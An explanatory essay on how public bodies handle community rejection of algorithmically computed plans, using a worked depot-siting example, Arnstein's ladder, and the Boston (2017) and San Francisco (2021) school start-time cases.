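# Override, appeal and re-engagement when a computed recommendation is rejected

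## What can follow when a community rejects a recommended plan

Public bodies use decision-support systems to rank building sites, draw up school timetables and bus routes, set housing targets and score individual cases. Such a system, which may be a program or just a formal method on a spreadsheet, scores or ranks the options and leaves the decision to someone else. The option ranked first is the top recommendation. Sometimes the people who would have to live with that option refuse it, and the public body then needs a rule for what happens next. The rule may be set by statute or just be office habit. Some rules let the refusal change the outcome, while others bring the top recommendation back after a delay with little or no change.

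The affected community is the people who would live with the decision, and the parties often dispute who belongs to it. A bus depot affects the neighbours who hear it, the passengers who need the buses and the taxpayers who pay for them.

An override is a decision by an official or a higher authority that replaces a recommendation or a community's refusal. For example, a council leader may set aside the computer's ranking because residents object, or a minister may set aside the residents' objection. An appeal is a request that a separate reviewer examine a decision and change it if it was wrong. Re-engagement means going back to the community after a refusal, with the same plan or a changed one. If the plan is the same or nearly the same, this is called resubmission. A veto is a refusal that ends the matter and that nobody can overrule. The fallback outcome is what happens if no proposal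 ever wins acceptance. Entrenchment is the effect of a rule under which the system's first choice tends to prevail whatever the community says, even if everyone acts in good faith.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, deals only with people overruling machines. It requires that the supervisors of a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. The rule does not give the people affected by a decision the same power to overrule it.

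### How scores and weights make a ranking

Suppose a town needs a new bus depot and has three candidate sites. Planners score each site from 0 to 10 on cost, access and quiet. Higher scores are better, so a cheap site scores high on cost, and a site whose noise would reach few homes scores high on quiet. These three aims are the system's objectives, and the planners give them weights of 0.5 for cost, 0.3 for access and 0.2 for quiet. One site, North, scores 9 on cost, 6 on access and 3 on quiet, so its total is 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 3, or 6.9.

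| Site | Cost (0.5) | Access (0.3) | Quiet (0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 9 | 6 | 3 | 6.9 |
| Centre | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6.3 |
| South | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5.9 |

North is the top recommendation. Centre scores about 9 per cent lower, which makes it what planners would call a near-optimal alternative, but it would affect the sleep of people nearby differently.

Choosing the weights is harder than doing the multiplication. Cho and Wu (2026) make this point about route planning in *AGORA*, a simulation study of public meetings about bus networks. No set of routes is best on passengers' costs, the operator's costs and coverage at once, so choosing among the efficient designs takes a value judgement that optimisation alone cannot supply.

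### What each response does to the depot

North's residents object to the noise. What happens then depends on which part of the calculation the town's rules let them reach.

| Response to the refusal | North | Centre | South | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal that only checks the arithmetic | 6.9 | 6.3 | 5.9 | North |
| Appeal that cuts North's quiet score to 0 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 5.9 | Tie, North and Centre |
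| Exclusion of North | out | 6.3 | 5.9 | Centre |
| New weights: 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.5 | South |

A reviewer who may only check the arithmetic will get the same answer. If the reviewer may also correct the scores, residents might prove that the noise would be far worse than the planners thought. But even cutting North's quiet score from 3 to 0, the bottom of the scale, only brings its total level with Centre's. As long as quiet has a weight of 0.2, no evidence about noise at North can put it behind another site.

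Judicial review in England and Wales resembles the arithmetic check. As the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review* page explains, the judge looks at how a public body reached its decision and does not substitute the court's own view of what the correct decision is. The body may then be able to make the same decision again if it does so lawfully, so a residents' association could win in court and still have the depot built in its area.

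*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) sets a more demanding standard for appeals. Reviewers would work to defined timelines and have access to material about the model or system wherever the reasons for a decision depend on it. They would have to respond to substantial points, and a public register would list appeals, their outcomes and any resulting rule changes. An appeal body of this kind could at least ask why quiet has a weight of 0.2. The register would probably be the most useful part for North's residents, since it connects a complaint about one site to the rule that produced it.

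Removing North from the list makes Centre the top-ranked site. North's residents might hold a veto over their own site, or the council leader might override the ranking on their behalf. A minimum standard could also rule North out. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, a British civil-service handbook, describes setting an absolute minimum on each criterion and eliminating options before the analysis, for cases where a good score on one criterion may not make up for a poor score on another. A minimum of 4 on quiet would have eliminated North before the scores were weighted. Excluding North doesn't change the weights, however, so Centre wins by the planners' original priorities, and Centre's residents may object too.

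A more fundamental response is to ask people again what matters to them. If their new weights are 0.3 for cost, 0.3 for access and 0.4 for quiet, South moves from last place to first. Smaller shifts can also change which option ranks first. If access stays at 0.3 and weight moves from cost to quiet, North leads until quiet reaches 0.3, Centre leads from there to one third, and South leads above that.

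How people are asked also matters. The British government's guide *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, updated in May 2024, rejects simple scoring and weighting of the kind the town used. In its example, safety matters a great deal to a family buying a car, but it should carry little weight if all the cars score about the same on it. Analysts should therefore set each weight by the "swing", which is the gap between the best and worst option on that criterion and how much that gap matters to the stakeholders. In the guide's worked table, one option leads its rival by 85 to 78.5, but raising the largest weight from 50 to 60 per cent and reducing two others puts the rival ahead by 83 to 82.5.

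The town ignored all this when it gave access a weight of 0.3, although the sites differ on it by only one point. If each column is rescaled so that the best site gets 100 and the worst gets 0, and the weights stay the same, Centre comes first with 54.5, ahead of North with 50 and South with 20. This does not prove that Centre is the right site, because a careful analyst would reset the weights after rescaling. But it suggests that North's lead depends partly on how the scores were scaled and not only on the sites.

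A community may also not have a single set of weights to give. In studies for *The urban right to AI*, a doctoral thesis on public space in Montréal (Mushkani, 2026), small groups of residents rated and ranked images of streets. They agreed more on some visible features than on social qualities such as inclusivity. Structured discussion brought them closer on some criteria, but they still disagreed on others. A weight of 0.4 for quiet could be the average of people who would say 0.1 and people who would say 0.7. The weights also depend on whom the town asks. If only North's residents answer, they can send the depot to South without South's residents having a say.

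### Whose refusal, and a refusal of what

A refusal by a group needs to be handled differently from a refusal by one person. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability, or how open a decision is to challenge, in terms of an individual layperson who has received an unfavourable decision. That definition suits a benefit claim, where an official can reverse one result without changing the others. It fits a decision about where to put a depot poorly, because the depot can't be moved for one household and kept for its neighbours, so an individual appeal could win at most something like double glazing.

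Even where people can get individual decisions reversed, the system may stay the same. For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on the regulation and design of AI and asked them to consider a French algorithm for detecting welfare fraud. Interviewees thought that individual challenges mainly serve individual interests and have less potential to change a system. They saw collective action, such as class actions, as a better way to challenge a pattern of decisions, though they thought it had not been explored enough in EU law. These findings are expert opinion, and the study did not measure what appeals achieve. Interviewees also said that some people may appeal only to cause delay, and that appeals may overwhelm an agency that handles them properly.

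The other distinction is between an objection to the facts and an objection to the aims. Someone who says "You measured the noise on a Sunday" is disputing a score, while someone who says "You care too much about money" is disputing a weight. *Multiattribute utility analysis as a framework for public participation* describes a real exercise in which stakeholders used a weighted method to select a site for a hazardous-waste facility. It credits much of the exercise's success to separating technical judgements about the likely consequences of each choice from value judgements about how serious those consequences are. Some questions involve both kinds of judgement. For example, deciding whether "quiet" means the average noise over a day or the loudest bus at five in the morning is partly a technical judgement and partly a judgement about whose sleep counts.

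Some objections fit neither category. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a survey of disputes over AI systems, finds that people contest a system's outputs, its design and, most broadly, the way its makers framed the problem. For example, critics of a system in Argentina for predicting teenage pregnancy said that it oversimplified a complex social problem. At North, a resident might similarly ask why the town needs a new depot at all. Changing the scores or weights cannot answer her, because the table lists only depots.

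If a town misunderstands what kind of objection residents are making, its reply will address the wrong one. Schmude and colleagues distinguish explanations of how a system works from explanations of why its use is justified. Showing North's residents exactly how the 6.9 was calculated is an explanation of the first kind, and it gives someone who objects to the 0.5 for cost no reason to accept that figure.

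### Arnstein's ladder

The council may ask residents for new weights and still be free to ignore their answer. The standard account of the difference between consulting people and giving them power is Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), which ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens have over the final plan. Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities, an American federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods.

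| Rung | Arnstein's grouping | What citizens get |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Full charge of a programme or institution |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | A majority of seats, or a veto if negotiation fails |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Shared decisions, under rules neither side can change alone |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | A right to advise, while officials decide |
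| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | A chance to give opinions |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Information, usually one way |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Treatment for their supposed failings |
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | A seat on a rubber-stamp committee |

The important division on Arnstein's ladder is between the fifth rung and the sixth. On the first five rungs, citizens may speak and officials may listen, but nothing obliges the officials to act on what they hear. One of Arnstein's examples resembles a dispute over a computed ranking. At a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, residents discussed where to put six playgrounds for small children. Black representatives pointed out that the plan gave four to the white district and two to theirs. The city official replied with a long technical explanation about costs per square foot and available property. Most of the residents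 did not follow it, and they endorsed the plan. Federal observers could see that fairer options existed within the budget.

The city of Philadelphia called community leaders to a hasty meeting and asked them to endorse an application of more than 400 pages. They protested and got a couple of weeks to review it. They then wrote a new section on participation, which the city adopted word for word. The residents' organisation gained five of eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for its own staff and running costs, and the power to hold back any plan until the two sides had negotiated their differences. Arnstein calls this power a veto, but federal law gave the city council the final veto, so the residents did not have one in the stricter sense of a refusal that nobody can overrule.

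Arnstein acknowledged that her ladder is a simplification, since neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc and real life might need 150 rungs. It also measures power rather than results, and residents with little power can still get a plan changed. In Denver, planners assumed that residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers were overcharging them. The residents explained that those shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead. This was only consultation, the fourth rung, but it changed the plan because the planners were willing to change it, which residents elsewhere could not count on.

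*The Right to AI* (2025) applies Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation to AI and places the users of most systems, at best, on the rungs of informing or consultation.

### Questions to ask of each case

A rung describes a whole relationship between citizens and officials, so it helps to examine each part of the procedure to see what a particular refusal can do.

- Who can say no? It may be a single household, the residents of North, a vote of the whole town or only an official. Someone else may be able to overrule them.
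- Who writes the next proposal? If the planners do, and they run the same program on the same inputs, they will get North again.
- What may change in it? The rules may open up the wording, the scores, the list of sites, the weights, or the question of whether to build at all. For the depot, that alone decided between North, Centre and South.
- How many rounds may there be? With one round, a refusal may count for a good deal. With no limit, the council can resubmit North until the objectors stop coming to meetings.
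- What is the fallback outcome? If the old depot simply stays open, delay hurts the council and strengthens the residents' hand. If the council may build at North once talks fail, it has little reason to offer them anything.

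## Boston, 2017: a computed school timetable withdrawn after protest

In December 2017 Boston Public Schools, the district that runs the city's 125 public schools, published a computed timetable and withdrew it fifteen days later. The existing timetable, most of which dated from 1990, stayed in force. That year, as Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin recount in *From School Buses to Start Times* (2019), the district sorted its schools into three tiers, starting at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, under a policy of rotating the tiers every five years, which it never carried out.

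Staggering school start times saves money because one bus can serve up to three schools in a morning. Transport accounted for more than a tenth of the district's $1 billion budget. But planners drew up bus routes by hand and could hardly work out what different start times would cost, so they mostly kept the existing times.

### What the algorithm optimised

The district opened a national competition for better bus routes in the winter of 2016, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, an article by the winning team and district officials. Dimitris Bertsimas, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and his doctoral students Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin won in 2017. Their program assigns pupils to stops, links the stops into several possible sets of trips for each school, and then picks one set per school so that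 buses can go straight from one school to the next. The district's hand-drawn routes had required 650 buses, and the program's routes required 530. To ease the transition, the district took only 50 buses off the road in the first year, which saved about $5 million.

None of this required a school to open at a different hour. The team then extended the model to the start times themselves. If each school S gets a start time t(S), the program looks for the set of times that makes this total as small as possible:

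Total = Σₖ wₖ × Σ cₖ(S, t(S), S′, t(S′))

Here k indexes the objectives, wₖ is the weight of objective k, and the inner sum runs over all pairs of schools S and S′. The costs apply to pairs because a bus can serve two schools in succession only if their times fit together. An objective that concerns one school at a time, such as keeping a high school from opening at 7:30, is a cost on that school alone. The district set the objectives and weights.

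There are too many combinations to try them all, so the program improves a timetable in steps. It picks a few schools at random, finds the best times for them while keeping the other schools' times fixed, and repeats this until it finds no further improvement. At that point, changing one school's time alone cannot lower the total. This weakened the case of parents who wanted an exception for their school, because by the district's own measure any exception would leave the city no better off and probably worse off.

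### Fifteen days in December

On 6 December the School Committee, the district's governing board, voted unanimously for a policy that set the aims of this timetable and all later ones. Under the policy, high schools should start later, elementary schools should finish earlier, schools with many special-education pupils should get priority, and the savings on buses should go to classrooms. The district was to pursue these aims equitably. It published the actual times the next evening.

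Boston.com's *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* reported that the plan gave new times to 105 of the 125 schools (84 per cent). The share of secondary pupils starting after 8:00 would rise from 27 per cent to over 94 per cent, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4 p.m. would fall from 33 per cent to 15 per cent. The median change was one hour, but WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* reported that 17 schools, mostly for younger children, would open at least two hours earlier and five at least two hours later. Estimates of the yearly saving range from $12 million, in the article by the team and district officials, to $20 million, in *Less Costly, More Equitable Bus Routes Possible, But Lack Political Will* (Sparks, 2019).

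At the Mendell Elementary School, the day would start at 7:15 instead of 9:30 and end at 1:55 instead of 4:10. Patrick Banfield, a lawyer with a five-year-old there, expected to pay thousands of dollars more for after-school care. The Henderson School, which teaches disabled and non-disabled pupils together from kindergarten through high school, would start at 7:15 instead of 8:30, even though the district wanted high schools to start later and had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile children. One three-year-old at the Henderson travelled with a nurse and a feeding tube, and her family needed almost two hours to get out of the house.

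The district's website suggested after-school programmes, letters to employers and transfers to other schools. WBUR pointed out that it did not offer to rerun the program for any school. The district offered no appeal either. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* that a program that could sort through so many timetables could also have shown families how a change for one school or neighbourhood would affect the others. The competition had not asked for such a tool, so the winners had no reason to build one.

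More than 8,000 people signed a petition against the timetable, and more than 80 parents, pupils and officials registered to complain at the School Committee's meeting on 13 December. Five city councillors asked the district to reconsider. One of them, council president Michelle Wu, said she would vote against the school budget if the plan went ahead.

Superintendent Tommy Chang first offered to adjust the plan. On 15 December he wrote that the policy was "sound" and that the district would adhere to it, but that he would settle the schedules in mid-January, after ten more public meetings. A week later he dropped the new times for 2018–19. In a letter printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he wrote that they had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". The letter did not repeal the policy of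 6 December, so the timetable's official aims remained in place. The parents had no veto, and Chang could have kept the new times if he had been willing to accept the political consequences.

### Why 17 meetings missed the objection

The district claimed that it had done 18 months of outreach and held 17 meetings, according to Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community*, and more than 10,000 people answered its survey. But accounts differ on what the survey asked. Banfield said that longer-standing Mendell parents remembered only general questions, such as whether they would favour an earlier start. Parents at a school that opens at 9:30 might well favour one without having 7:15 in mind. Bertsimas and colleagues describe a more exact survey, in which parents and staff rated every quarter-hour from 7:00 to 9:30 on a scale from 1 to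 7.

The district knew that the most popular start times were between 8:00 and 8:30. It did not make that preference the main objective because parents disagreed even within a single school, so any time would have supporters and critics. Raising the survey's satisfaction score by one point could also require dozens more buses and cost tens of millions of dollars. The district therefore turned to broader aims on which people seemed to agree. This was a reasonable response to an expensive problem, but it gave little weight to the survey answers that came closest to predicting the protest.

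The Boston Education Justice Alliance, a group of parents and students, acknowledged in the Bay State Banner's *BPS start time process showed little respect for parents students* that most parents at the meetings had supported later high school start times, but wrote that nobody had asked them whether they would accept earlier elementary start times in return. Goodman likewise says that the meetings did not show families how their own schedules would change or let them try out the model. The meetings were consultation, the fourth rung on Arnstein's ladder, but they did not consult families about the schedule changes they later rejected.

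The official aims did not address one objection, the size of the change, though the model could have. In their technical appendix, Bertsimas and colleagues list "limiting change" among the possible objectives they explored with the district, and describe adding a penalty whenever a school's start time differs from its present one. Wu wanted no school to move by more than an hour from one year to the next. The program already works from a list of permitted times for each school, so her rule would only have required shortening those lists. It would presumably have reduced the savings or left more teenagers with early starts. The district had explored tens of thousands of trade-offs but showed the public only one timetable, so families could not choose a plan with smaller changes that did slightly worse on the official aims.

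Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, thought that better explanation would have made a large difference. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* (2018), he argued that people who understood the aims would have agreed that the new schedule was better on the whole. He praised a simulation, published by the Boston Globe after the plan was withdrawn, in which readers could vary cost, parents' preferences and pupils' health. Goodman thinks that more families might have accepted a somewhat less equitable version that gave more weight to stability, but also that the change may have been unacceptable however the district explained it. Her doubt seems right for at least some families, since a parent who understood the trade-offs could still have nobody to collect a five-year-old at 1:55.

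### Whose refusal it was

Ito first sided with the protesters. He co-signed a newspaper article, published on the day of the withdrawal, that objected to how the city had set the algorithm's priorities. He changed his mind after Delarue and Martin asked to meet him and showed him a photograph of the protesting parents. Nearly all of them were white, in a school system where about 15 per cent of families were white.

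The old timetable favoured better-off areas. Bertsimas and colleagues found that elementary pupils in richer neighbourhoods tended to start later, with a correlation of 0.78 between a neighbourhood's household income and its elementary pupils' average start time. Chang told the meeting of 13 December that 10 per cent of white elementary pupils started before 8:00, against 31 per cent of black and 27 per cent of Latino pupils. GBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes For Elementary Students* (2017) reported that just under half of each group would start before 8:00 under the new plan.

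Those figures also support the critics. The plan closed the racial gap among young children by giving many more of them early starts, including black and Latino children. QUEST, a parent group, asked in *BPS's Office of Equity statement on start times* whether a plan that "equitably distributes hardship" was a good one. The plan looks better if older pupils are included. Goodman reports from the district's equity analysis that about 54 per cent of pupils in each major racial group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00. Under the old timetable, the share was only 39 per cent for white pupils, the best-placed group. The plan could therefore have helped a black family's teenager while hurting their six-year-old.

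The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, called the move "shameful". In its letter, written with other groups, it argued that parents of colour were more often in low-wage jobs with inflexible hours, and would struggle to arrange their work around a school day that ended before two or to pay for extra care. At the meeting of 13 December, Antonia Rodriguez, a single mother of five, said she already could not afford after-school programmes. The NAACP and its allies still wanted the old timetable changed. In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools' Re-evaluation of Bell Times*, they supported later start times for high schools and asked for an equity assessment that went beyond an equal spread of start times.

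The disagreement was about whether an equal share of early starts is an equal burden. The district couldn't tell from its survey, because schools with more disadvantaged pupils had lower response rates and, as Bertsimas and colleagues acknowledge, the answers did not show whether poorer households wanted different times for their younger children because of their work. The claim that the plan was good for poorer families was therefore based on how it distributed the times, with little evidence that those families preferred them. The NAACP's argument about wages and the cost of childcare was plausible, but it wasn't based on a count of families either.

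A crowded meeting can be a poor measure of public opinion. *Who Participates in Local Government?* (Einstein, Palmer and Glick, 2019) used the minutes of planning and zoning meetings in Massachusetts to identify people who spoke about new housing, and matched them to the voter file. The speakers were more likely than other voters to be older, male, long-standing residents and homeowners, and they opposed new housing far more often than the general public did. School meetings draw a different crowd, so the findings on age and home ownership may not apply to them. But people who expect a large personal loss probably have more reason to attend either kind of meeting. In Boston, many high-school pupils and their parents celebrated their new times online, which put less pressure on Chang than a packed committee room did.

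That is a reason to discount the number of protesters, but it doesn't refute their arguments. The civil-rights groups objected too, and the strength of their argument about work and childcare doesn't depend on how many people came to the meeting.

### How such withdrawals come about

Boston withdrew its timetable quickly, but otherwise the case followed a common pattern. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study by Johnson and colleagues, examines 40 campaigns against algorithms that critics considered harmful. In 24 of them, at least one organisation abandoned the system. The researchers chose cases partly for their variety and for how well the public record documented them, so these figures do not give a success rate for such campaigns.

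The study divides the process into six phases, which can overlap or repeat. In the first, discovery, people learn that a system exists or that it does harm. Diagnosis is the search for evidence, and dissemination is the spread of the criticism. The fourth phase is dialogue with the system's owner, which leads to the fifth, a decision to repair the system, abandon it or leave it alone. The last phase, death, covers the winding down of the system and whatever it leaves behind.

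Boston reached a decision in fifteen days. Diagnosis took almost no time because every family could read its school's new start time off a list. In many of the other campaigns, it was delayed because critics could not get access to the model or its data. Wu's office compiled a spreadsheet of the changes, and the petition and press coverage spread the complaint. Chang tried to repair the timetable before abandoning it, as many owners in the study did with their systems. Most of the abandoned systems were ended by their owners' choice. Decisions forced by courts or regulators took much longer, often years. Publicity could speed up decisions elsewhere too. Oregon's human-services department decided to stop using a tool for screening child-welfare calls two weeks after a critical Associated Press report.

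The study treats abandonment as a way of ending harm, which fits Boston only in part. Dropping the computed timetable spared thousands of young children a very early start, but it also kept the early high-school starts that the plan was meant to end.

### What the further consultation produced

In his letter of 22 December, Chang promised "a wider circle of voices" and a new schedule for later years. In January 2019 Bertsimas and colleagues still described the plan as delayed, and said the district was gathering views so that it could adjust the weights and constraints. That March, Sparks reported that parents' opposition was still blocking the plan. By September 2019, according to MuckRock's *After early detours, algorithmic bus routing heads for more schools*, the district had scrapped the start-time proposal, and a new superintendent planned to re-examine school transport because so many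 buses ran late. Twenty-one months after Chang's letter, the district still had no replacement timetable. Chang had resigned by then, and Scharfenberg says in *Computers Can Solve Your Problem. You May Not Like The Answer* that the plan's failure played a part.

The district kept the computed bus routes. In August 2019, it was in its third year of running the routing program each summer to make a master schedule, which staff then changed by hand during the year, according to Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019). Delarue and Martin later worked with San Francisco, whose redesigned timetable saves more than $5 million a year, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025).

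The old timetable most clearly benefited families whose elementary schools already started between 8:00 and 9:00, which were more common in whiter and richer areas. It also suited some parents at schools that opened at 9:30. Jane Miller, who started the petition, had chosen her children's school partly for its late start, because their father worked nights and saw them in the mornings. Those who lost out included the roughly three-quarters of high-school pupils who started before 8:00. Poorer pupils in this group were more likely to have the earliest starts. The Boston Teachers Union welcomed the withdrawal but said it would be hard news for many schools with longer days that ran from 9:30 until after 4:10. The district also gave up at least $12 million a year that it had meant to spend in classrooms.

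## San Francisco, 2021: changing the computed plan with the people it affects

Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, who had helped write Boston's program, got another chance to work on a school timetable in December 2020, when the chief of operations of the San Francisco Unified School District (SFUSD) contacted Delarue. A new state law, SB 328, would bar the district's middle schools from starting before 8:00 and its high schools before 8:30, beginning in July 2022. Before the pandemic, SFUSD schools had started at 18 different times by one count and 19 by another.

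Boston's district had shown families one finished timetable, but in San Francisco Delarue, Martin and Zhen Lian, a researcher now at Yale, gave the district a tool for exploring many possible timetables. In this approach, called interactive optimisation, people look at a computed plan, change the requirements the program must satisfy, and get a new plan. Their paper on the project, *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, attributes the failure of earlier attempts that had used state-of-the-art algorithms to policy problems.

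### A timetable in tens of seconds

Boston's program took about 30 minutes to produce a timetable, according to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue teaches. For San Francisco, the team replaced the detailed bus routing with a much simpler estimate of transport costs. The new program was less precise but needed only tens of seconds. Delarue says the team wanted plans that were "good enough" and would not overrun the bus budget, even if they weren't the best.

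The program searched more than a septillion (1 followed by 24 zeros) possible timetables and narrowed them to a few thousand good ones. The team then built a Google spreadsheet where policymakers ticked boxes for the constraints they wanted and saw the best timetables that met them. They chose a timetable in which many neighbouring elementary schools finish at the same time, so that their teachers can train together.

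In an early abstract of the paper, Lian describes the difficulty as a chicken-and-egg problem. Officials know what a timetable should achieve but need researchers to compute it, and the researchers don't know the district well enough to set the goals themselves. Normally the officials ask for a plan, wait for it and explain what is wrong with it to the researchers, who change their model and run it again. The team's simple mathematical model of this dependence implies that reducing it helps more than making either group faster, so a district should spend money on better interactive tools before faster algorithms. With the spreadsheet, an official could find out without the researchers' help that an idea cost too much.

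Accounts differ on who used the tools. UVA Darden and INFORMS, the society that publishes the journal, describe the users as policymakers and district leaders. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) says that principals, parents, administrators and transport coordinators used them. If only officials used them, San Francisco's families had little more direct power over the plan than Boston's did, although San Francisco's officials were better able to deal with an objection before it became a protest.

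### What changed, and who was unhappy

The district had its new start times by April 2021, announced them in May and introduced them on 16 August. Every school would start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, far enough apart for one bus to serve three schools. SFUSD (2021) reported that 48 schools would keep their start time, 27 would move by half an hour or less, 37 by 40 to 50 minutes and 15 by an hour or more. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* counts all 133 schools as having an updated schedule. Both may be true, because the district also gave every school an early finish one day a week.

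The savings figures don't match either. The district expected to save about $3 million a year on transport, while the paper reports more than $5 million and UVA Darden nearly $5.5 million.

San Francisco's plan required much smaller changes from families than Boston's, where the median change was an hour. Boston could also keep its old timetable indefinitely if it rejected the new one, while San Francisco's old timetable would have become illegal within a year. The pandemic had already disrupted routines, so few San Francisco parents had a working morning schedule to defend. SFUSD pointed out that schools had not used their old schedules for more than a year. Any of these differences could explain why San Francisco's plan survived, and it might have survived without the spreadsheet.

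The main evidence on how families felt is a survey from spring 2022. SFUSD (2022) invited all families and staff of elementary and K-8 schools (kindergarten to eighth grade) to take it. The paper puts the survey's size at about 27,000 parents and staff, and INFORMS puts it at nearly 28,000. Both INFORMS and UVA Darden report that a majority approved of the changes.

*Surprise?* (2023), a Georgia Tech student poster on the survey data, reports less favourable results. It counts 6,304 responses, 531 of them blank on the main question, and gives an average satisfaction of 3.26, where 3 is neutral and 4 is "somewhat satisfied". The larger figures may count the people invited. If so, about 23 per cent answered, which would fit the poster's response rates for individual schools, from under 10 per cent to almost 50. But the poster does not explain how its responses relate to the 27,000, and it may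 cover only some of them.

Satisfaction depended heavily on which of the three times a family got.

| Group | Average satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Got first choice of start time | 4.09 |
| Got second choice | 2.73 |
| Got third choice | 1.84 |
| Asian families | 3.41 |
| White families | 3.24 |
| African American families | 2.98 |
| American Indian or Alaskan Native families | 2.90 |

The poster reports that, after allowing for differences between schools, each minute later that a school started lowered satisfaction by 0.031 points. If the effect is steady, a 50-minute delay would lower satisfaction by about 1.5 points. The responses therefore probably reflect whether families liked their new time more than what they thought of how the district chose it. Reweighting the responses to match the district's population changed the average by at most 0.04 points. Reweighting corrects for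 underrepresented groups, but not for the possibility that the angriest or happiest people within each group were the most likely to reply.

A survey of this kind, however well run, cannot show that interactive optimisation worked, because it has no comparison group, such as similar schools given new times by a program their officials could not adjust. The majority might also have approved of a timetable computed as Boston's was, if it moved few schools by an hour.

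The survey also left out the high schools. Under a law meant to give teenagers more sleep, the day at Lowell High School now ended at 4:00 instead of 3:35, according to *How Lowellites are managing time with the new bell schedule* in the student newspaper, The Lowell. Isabella Jones, a senior with a job that started at 4:15, could get there on time only by dropping her last class and taking an optional one at 7:40 in the morning, so she slept less.

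### Finding a different plan at almost the same cost

San Francisco could offer its officials a choice because many quite different timetables cost nearly the same. A two-step search can find such near-optimal alternatives. The first step finds the cheapest plan, x*, and its cost, C*:

C* = the smallest C(x), over all permitted plans x

The second step sets a limit on extra cost, e, and looks for the plan that differs most from x* without breaking the limit:

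maximise D(x, x*), subject to C(x) ≤ (1 + e)C*

If e is 0.05, the second plan may cost up to 5 per cent more than the cheapest. D is whatever measure of difference the planners choose. For a timetable it could be the total number of minutes by which schools' start times differ between the two plans:

D(x, x*) = Σ |h(x, q) − h(x*, q)|, summed over all schools q

where h(x, q) is the time at which school q starts under plan x. To get a third plan, planners can repeat the second step and look for one that is far from both of the first two.

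Suppose three schools in a small district share buses, so each needs a different start time. The high school, Hill, can't legally start at 7:50. That leaves four possible timetables, which differ in cost because the buses drive different distances between schools.

| Plan | Mill Elementary | Park Elementary | Hill High | Yearly bus cost | Minutes moved from plan 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7:50 | 9:30 | 8:40 | $1,000,000 | 0 |
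| 2 | 7:50 | 8:40 | 9:30 | $1,020,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 9:30 | 7:50 | 8:40 | $1,030,000 | 200 |
| 4 | 8:40 | 7:50 | 9:30 | $1,080,000 | 200 |

Plan 1 is the cheapest, and Mill's parents reject it because 7:50 is too early. With e at 0.05, the cost limit is $1,050,000, which rules out plan 4. Of the remaining plans, plan 3 differs most from plan 1. It moves Mill to 9:30 and costs 3 per cent more.

This result depended on two choices that look technical, the value of e and the measure of difference, D. If the district had set e at 0.02, only plan 2 would have fitted under the limit, and Mill would still start at 7:50. The same happens if D counts the pupils whose start time changes. If Mill and Park have 300 pupils each and Hill has 1,000, plan 2 scores 1,300 and plan 3 only 600, so the search picks plan 2. Once planners know the objection, they do better to search for the cheapest plan in which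 Mill doesn't start at 7:50. The broader search is useful earlier, when nobody yet knows what people will object to.

Plan 3 also gives Park the 7:50 start. The district has met one school's objection for an extra 3 per cent, but it may have given another school a reason to object.

Energy planners use the same technique, which they call modelling to generate alternatives. Neumann and Brown (2021), in *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model*, applied it to a model of a fully renewable European electricity system. Allowing costs to rise by just 0.5 per cent opened up a wide range of possible investments. But to stay within 10 per cent of the lowest cost, the system still needed either onshore or offshore wind, along with some hydrogen storage and a stronger grid. Planners facing opposition to onshore turbines could therefore have considered offshore ones instead,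 but would have found it much harder to do without wind altogether.

### Three ways to treat an objection

Mill's parents say that 7:50 is too early. The district can add their objection to the program as a constraint, a weight or a new objective, and the choice affects how much the plan can change in response.

A constraint is the strongest way to change the plan. If the district forbids a 7:50 start at Mill, the program can't produce a schedule that includes one, whatever the effect on the rest of the plan. But constraints can conflict. *Optimization Meets Participation*, by Yahyazadeh Jeloudar, Mentzer and Lo, describes this problem in another San Francisco project, which drew zones within which families would choose among several schools. No map could satisfy all of the district's ideal constraints, which included an exact racial balance between zones. Somebody had to decide which constraints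 to relax, and the people involved could disagree about that too. The order in which a district hears objections may also matter, because each constraint it accepts leaves fewer options for the next group.

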